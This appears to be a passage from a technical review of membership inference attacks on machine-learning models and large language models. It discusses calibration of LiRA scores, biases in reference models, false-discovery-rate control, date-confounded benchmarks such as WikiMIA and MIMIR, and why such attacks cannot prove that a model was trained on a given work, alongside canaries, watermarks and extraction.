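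Jälkö and colleagues correct this by standardising each score with the mean and standard deviation of the example's own OUT models, as offline LiRA already does. If the OUT scores are normally distributed, a single threshold then gives every example the same FPR. In the worked example, a threshold of 3.09 sets that rate at 0.1%. The attack then identifies 13.8% of the sensitive members and 0.2% of the others, or 2.5% of members overall, compared with 5.1% using the pooled likelihood ratio.

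The higher figure is correct for an attacker who cares only about the total number of false positives, because the likelihood ratio concentrates them on the examples where accepting them yields the most detections. But the figure overstates what the attack could achieve if every non-member had to have the same probability of being falsely flagged as a member.

Jälkö and colleagues tested the correction at 1% FPR on census records and on CIFAR-10 classifiers adapted from pretrained models. For comparison, they trained 4,096 models and measured the TPR separately for each example. The TPR from pooled raw LiRA scores was higher than the average of these per-example TPRs in every setting, while the TPR from pooled standardised scores was close to that average, even with only 64 reference models.

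### Reference models that are too similar

Jälkö and colleagues also found a bias in how researchers usually train reference models, including those for LiRA. Every training set is a random part, often half, of one fixed pool. Two random halves share about half of their examples, whereas independent samples from a large population would share almost none. The models' scores therefore vary less than they should. Sampling theory gives the size of the effect:

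observed variance ≈ true variance × (1 − training set size / pool size)

If each training set is half the pool, the estimated variance is half the true variance, so the estimated standard deviation is 71% of the true one. The gap between IN and OUT scores then looks 1.41 times as large relative to the spread. An attack whose true AUC is 0.69 would appear to have an AUC of 0.76.

The bias also affects thresholds if the target's training data came from outside the pool. In the worst case, where all the variation comes from the choice of training data, a threshold that seems to be 3.09 standard deviations above the OUT mean is only 2.18 above it, so the FPR would be 1.4% instead of 0.1%.

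The true error should be smaller, because some of the variation comes from random initial weights and other sources that the pool doesn't affect. Jälkö and colleagues offer two corrections. The simple one divides the whole observed variance by the factor in brackets. The more careful one uses models trained with pools of two sizes to estimate how much of the variance the factor applies to. On a set of tissue images, both brought the AUC close to the value for independent samples. On census records, the simple one overcorrected when the training sets were a large part of the pool, and the careful one was usually closer.

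### Controlling the share of false accusations

An attacker can also aim for a given precision directly. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of non-members among the examples an attack flags. Their procedure can use scores from many existing attacks, including LiRA:

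1. The attacker sets aside n known non-members as a comparison set and gives each one a score, with lower scores looking more like membership.
2. Each candidate gets a p-value, (1 + number of comparison scores no higher than the candidate's) / (n + 1). A small p-value means that few known non-members look as much like members.
3. The attacker sorts the p-values of all T candidates and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most α × k / T. The attack flags those k candidates.

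The last step is the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Zhao and colleagues prove that it keeps the FDR at or below α times the share of non-members among the candidates.

The threshold becomes stricter when members are rare, because fewer candidates have small p-values. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates and α is 10%. To flag 50 of them, the attack needs 50 p-values of 0.005% or less. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so the comparison set must contain at least 19,999 non-members.

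The proof assumes that non-member candidates are exchangeable with the comparison set, which means that their scores would be equally likely in any order. This is weaker than independence, but it fails if the comparison set comes from a different source or period. In Zhao and colleagues' method, it can also fail when the data match perfectly, because the comparison scores come from the attacker's own models and the candidates' scores come from the target model. If the target is more confident than the attacker's models, non-members get p-values that are too small. LiRA's thresholds also depend on the attacker's models matching the target.

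One of the paper's results suggests this happened. In a test with LiRA scores on CIFAR-10, half of the candidates were non-members and the target FDR, α, was 15%. The observed FDR was 14.5%, just within the target but almost twice the theorem's limit of 7.5% (15% × 0.5). If 99% of the candidates were non-members, the limit would be almost 15%, and a similar error could push the FDR far above the target. Zhao and colleagues tested FDR control only on pools with 25% or 50% non-members, so their results don't show whether FDR control works when members are rare.

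### Benchmarks that separate members by date

Attackers can rarely train reference models that match a large language model, so they depend more on known non-members. But WikiMIA, BookMIA and PatentMIA separate members from non-members by date, so anything in a text that reveals its date also predicts membership.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how far this goes with "blind" classifiers that never query the target. On WikiMIA, they first called a text a member if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. This rule found 52.3% of members at 5% FPR, more than the best published attack. A classifier that used word counts found 94.7%. They found similar problems in every benchmark they examined, including these:

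| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month before and after the cut-off | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last three datasets were designed to make the groups comparable, but differences remained. The Project Gutenberg books were matched by original publication date, but the site had changed the format of the text it adds at the start of each book. In LAION-MI, a translation program had produced the non-members' captions, so they lacked some unusual characters that appeared in the members' captions. The arXiv papers were only a month apart, but the later ones were about 25 times as likely to mention "GPT-4", which came out that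 month.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), reached the same conclusion with another word-count classifier. It had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years, and 0.94 on BookMIA, where they included fragments of contractions such as "didn" and "wasn". Part of the BookMIA result comes from recognising particular authors. When Das and colleagues split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, their classifier's AUC fell to 0.80, still far above chance.

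The blind classifiers' success means that a high score on these benchmarks is not evidence of membership leakage unless something else rules out dates as the explanation. It doesn't prove that the attacks detect dates, because the classifiers had an advantage over the attacks in training on labelled members and non-members from the same benchmark.

The training data of a model with a 2022 cut-off includes many texts about the events of 2016 and none about those of 2023, so the model should have a lower loss on an article about 2016 than on one about 2023, even if it trained on neither. A reference model with the same cut-off would share this advantage, so subtracting its score would remove most of the effect. Token frequencies and temperature-scaled likelihoods don't provide this comparison, so the gains reported for DC-PDD and ACMIA on WikiMIA could partly reflect better detection of old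 text.

Neither Das and colleagues nor Meeus and colleagues tested PatentMIA, where both attacks had some of their largest gains. Its members and non-members also differ by date, but it is unknown how well a patent's wording alone predicts which group it belongs to. A word-count classifier would be an easy first check.

The same mismatch can mislead an attacker who sets a threshold. Suppose new articles score on average one standard deviation lower than old articles that the model never trained on. A threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the new articles would give about 9% on the old ones. An accusation would normally be about an old article.

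### MIMIR and the cost of removing overlap

MIMIR avoids the date problem by drawing members and non-members from the training and test parts of the Pile, a large text collection used to train the Pythia models. Duan, Suri and colleagues built it for *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and tested five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Almost all the attacks were close to guessing. On text from the whole Pile, the AUC for the largest model was 0.513 with the raw loss, 0.521 with Min-K% and 0.511 with Mattern and colleagues' neighbour attack. Subtracting a reference model's loss worked best, at 0.558, but Duan and colleagues had chosen that reference model after trying several, most of which did poorly.

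They attribute these results partly to brief training on a lot of data, as Hayes and colleagues' later experiments also suggest, and partly to overlap between members and non-members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-token sequences in a non-member from Wikipedia also appear in the training data, compared with 41.0% for PubMed Central and 76.9% for GitHub code.

This overlap makes a false positive harder to define. A non-member might be a lightly edited copy of a training document, and an attack that flagged it would have correctly detected that the model trained on nearly the same text. The attacks Duan and colleagues tested usually miss such copies. When the researchers changed a small fraction of a member's tokens, the attacks confidently classified the result as a non-member, although a copyright holder would see little difference between the two texts.

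To reduce the overlap, Duan and colleagues made the strict version of MIMIR, which limits shared seven-token sequences to 20%. But a text that shares so little with the training data is unusual, so this filter brings back the problem that the random split had solved. Meeus and colleagues measured the difference with their word-count classifier, and the table shows its AUC.

| Source | Random split of the Pile | MIMIR, loose | MIMIR, strict |
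|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| PubMed Central | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

The loose version looks sound except on GitHub, where typical code overlaps so much with the training data that even the loose filter leaves mostly unusual files. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the groups match, since a better classifier might find differences that don't show up in word counts.

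The main results for ACMIA on MIMIR use the strict version, where the raw loss alone has an AUC of about 0.80. This is higher than 0.513 because the strict version's non-members are harder to predict, not because the models leak more. A score that measures only difficulty would therefore do well.

A perfect correction for difficulty should lower the AUC on the strict version, because it would remove most of the difference between the two groups. A calibrated score that beats the raw loss there may be better at detecting unusual text rather than members. A gain on the strict version is therefore poor evidence that a correction works, and a drop would not show that it fails.

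The loose version without GitHub is a fairer test. Meeus and colleagues ran nine attacks on it, including Min-K% and Min-K%++, and none did significantly better than guessing. They did not test ACMIA. On the loose Wikipedia texts, ACMIA detected about twice as many members as the raw loss. This is the best evidence so far that ACMIA's correction detects some pretraining members, although only at a 5% FPR.

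### Why a clean benchmark does not prove an accusation

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a court could not use even a flawless benchmark to determine how likely a particular accusation is to be false. The relevant FPR is specific to the disputed work, and measuring it would require retraining the model many times without that work, which is not feasible for a large commercial model.

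An attack's false positive rate (FPR) on other non-members can differ from its chance of falsely flagging the disputed work. Zhang and colleagues imagine a disputed work that the model never trains on. The model's loss on that work is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other non-member is always 1. An attack that flags losses below 0.5 would have a measured FPR of 0% on the other non-members, but it would falsely flag the disputed work half the time.

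Researchers have proposed two ways to find better comparisons. One is to use works published just before the model's cut-off date as possible members and works published just after it as non-members. This reduces the difference in dates, but it only covers works from a few weeks. It therefore cannot test older works, which are the most likely to be memorised because other sites have had time to copy them. The developer may also have last collected data from that source long before the cut-off date, in which case none of the possible members were in the training data.

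The other approach is to compare a published work with unpublished drafts. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so the model might predict it better even if it had trained on neither. Publication also changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen at random between naming her hero Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia, but not on the books, would still predict passages about Harry Potter better than the same passages about Leo Osborne. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the books.

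Zhang and colleagues do not object to membership inference in experiments and privacy audits where the researchers control the training data, because those researchers can measure the false positive rate properly.

### Evidence with a known false positive rate

A publisher can make a valid comparison possible by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random code to each article, perhaps hidden in the web page's source, and recording it. Later, the publisher computes the model's loss on the real code and on the other codes they could have drawn, and checks where the real one ranks. If the model never trained on the code, every code is equally likely to be the real one, so

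FPR ≤ k / number of possible codes

when the publisher makes an accusation only if the real code ranks in the top k. With 10,000 possible codes, a place in the top 10 has an FPR of at most 0.1%. This holds however strange the model is, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw and not from the training.

Difficulty calibration could still help here, because some codes, such as 123456789, are easier to predict than others. Subtracting a reference model's loss before ranking should make a memorised code stand out more, and the bound still holds as long as the correction doesn't depend on which code the publisher drew. The real code must also stay out of other texts, so it should be something nobody would quote. Codes cannot help with works already in circulation, and they fail to detect training if the developer removes them or the model doesn't memorise them.

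A watermark applies the same idea to a whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the publisher's text slightly favours words from one of them. If a model trained on enough of this text, its output will favour those words too, and the publisher can calculate how likely that is by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training when only 5% of the training text had a watermark, but few publishers supply that much of a commercial model's data.

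For existing works, they recommend extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. If all plausible continuations of a prompt were equally likely, the false positive rate would be at most about the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion continuations, the limit is about one in a million. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, so the accuser should use short prompts and a long, unpredictable passage of perhaps 50 tokens. A match is then very strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, although the developer may have got it from a site that had copied it.

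Extraction misses most members, however, including in practice the ones that LiRA detected in Hayes and colleagues' experiment.
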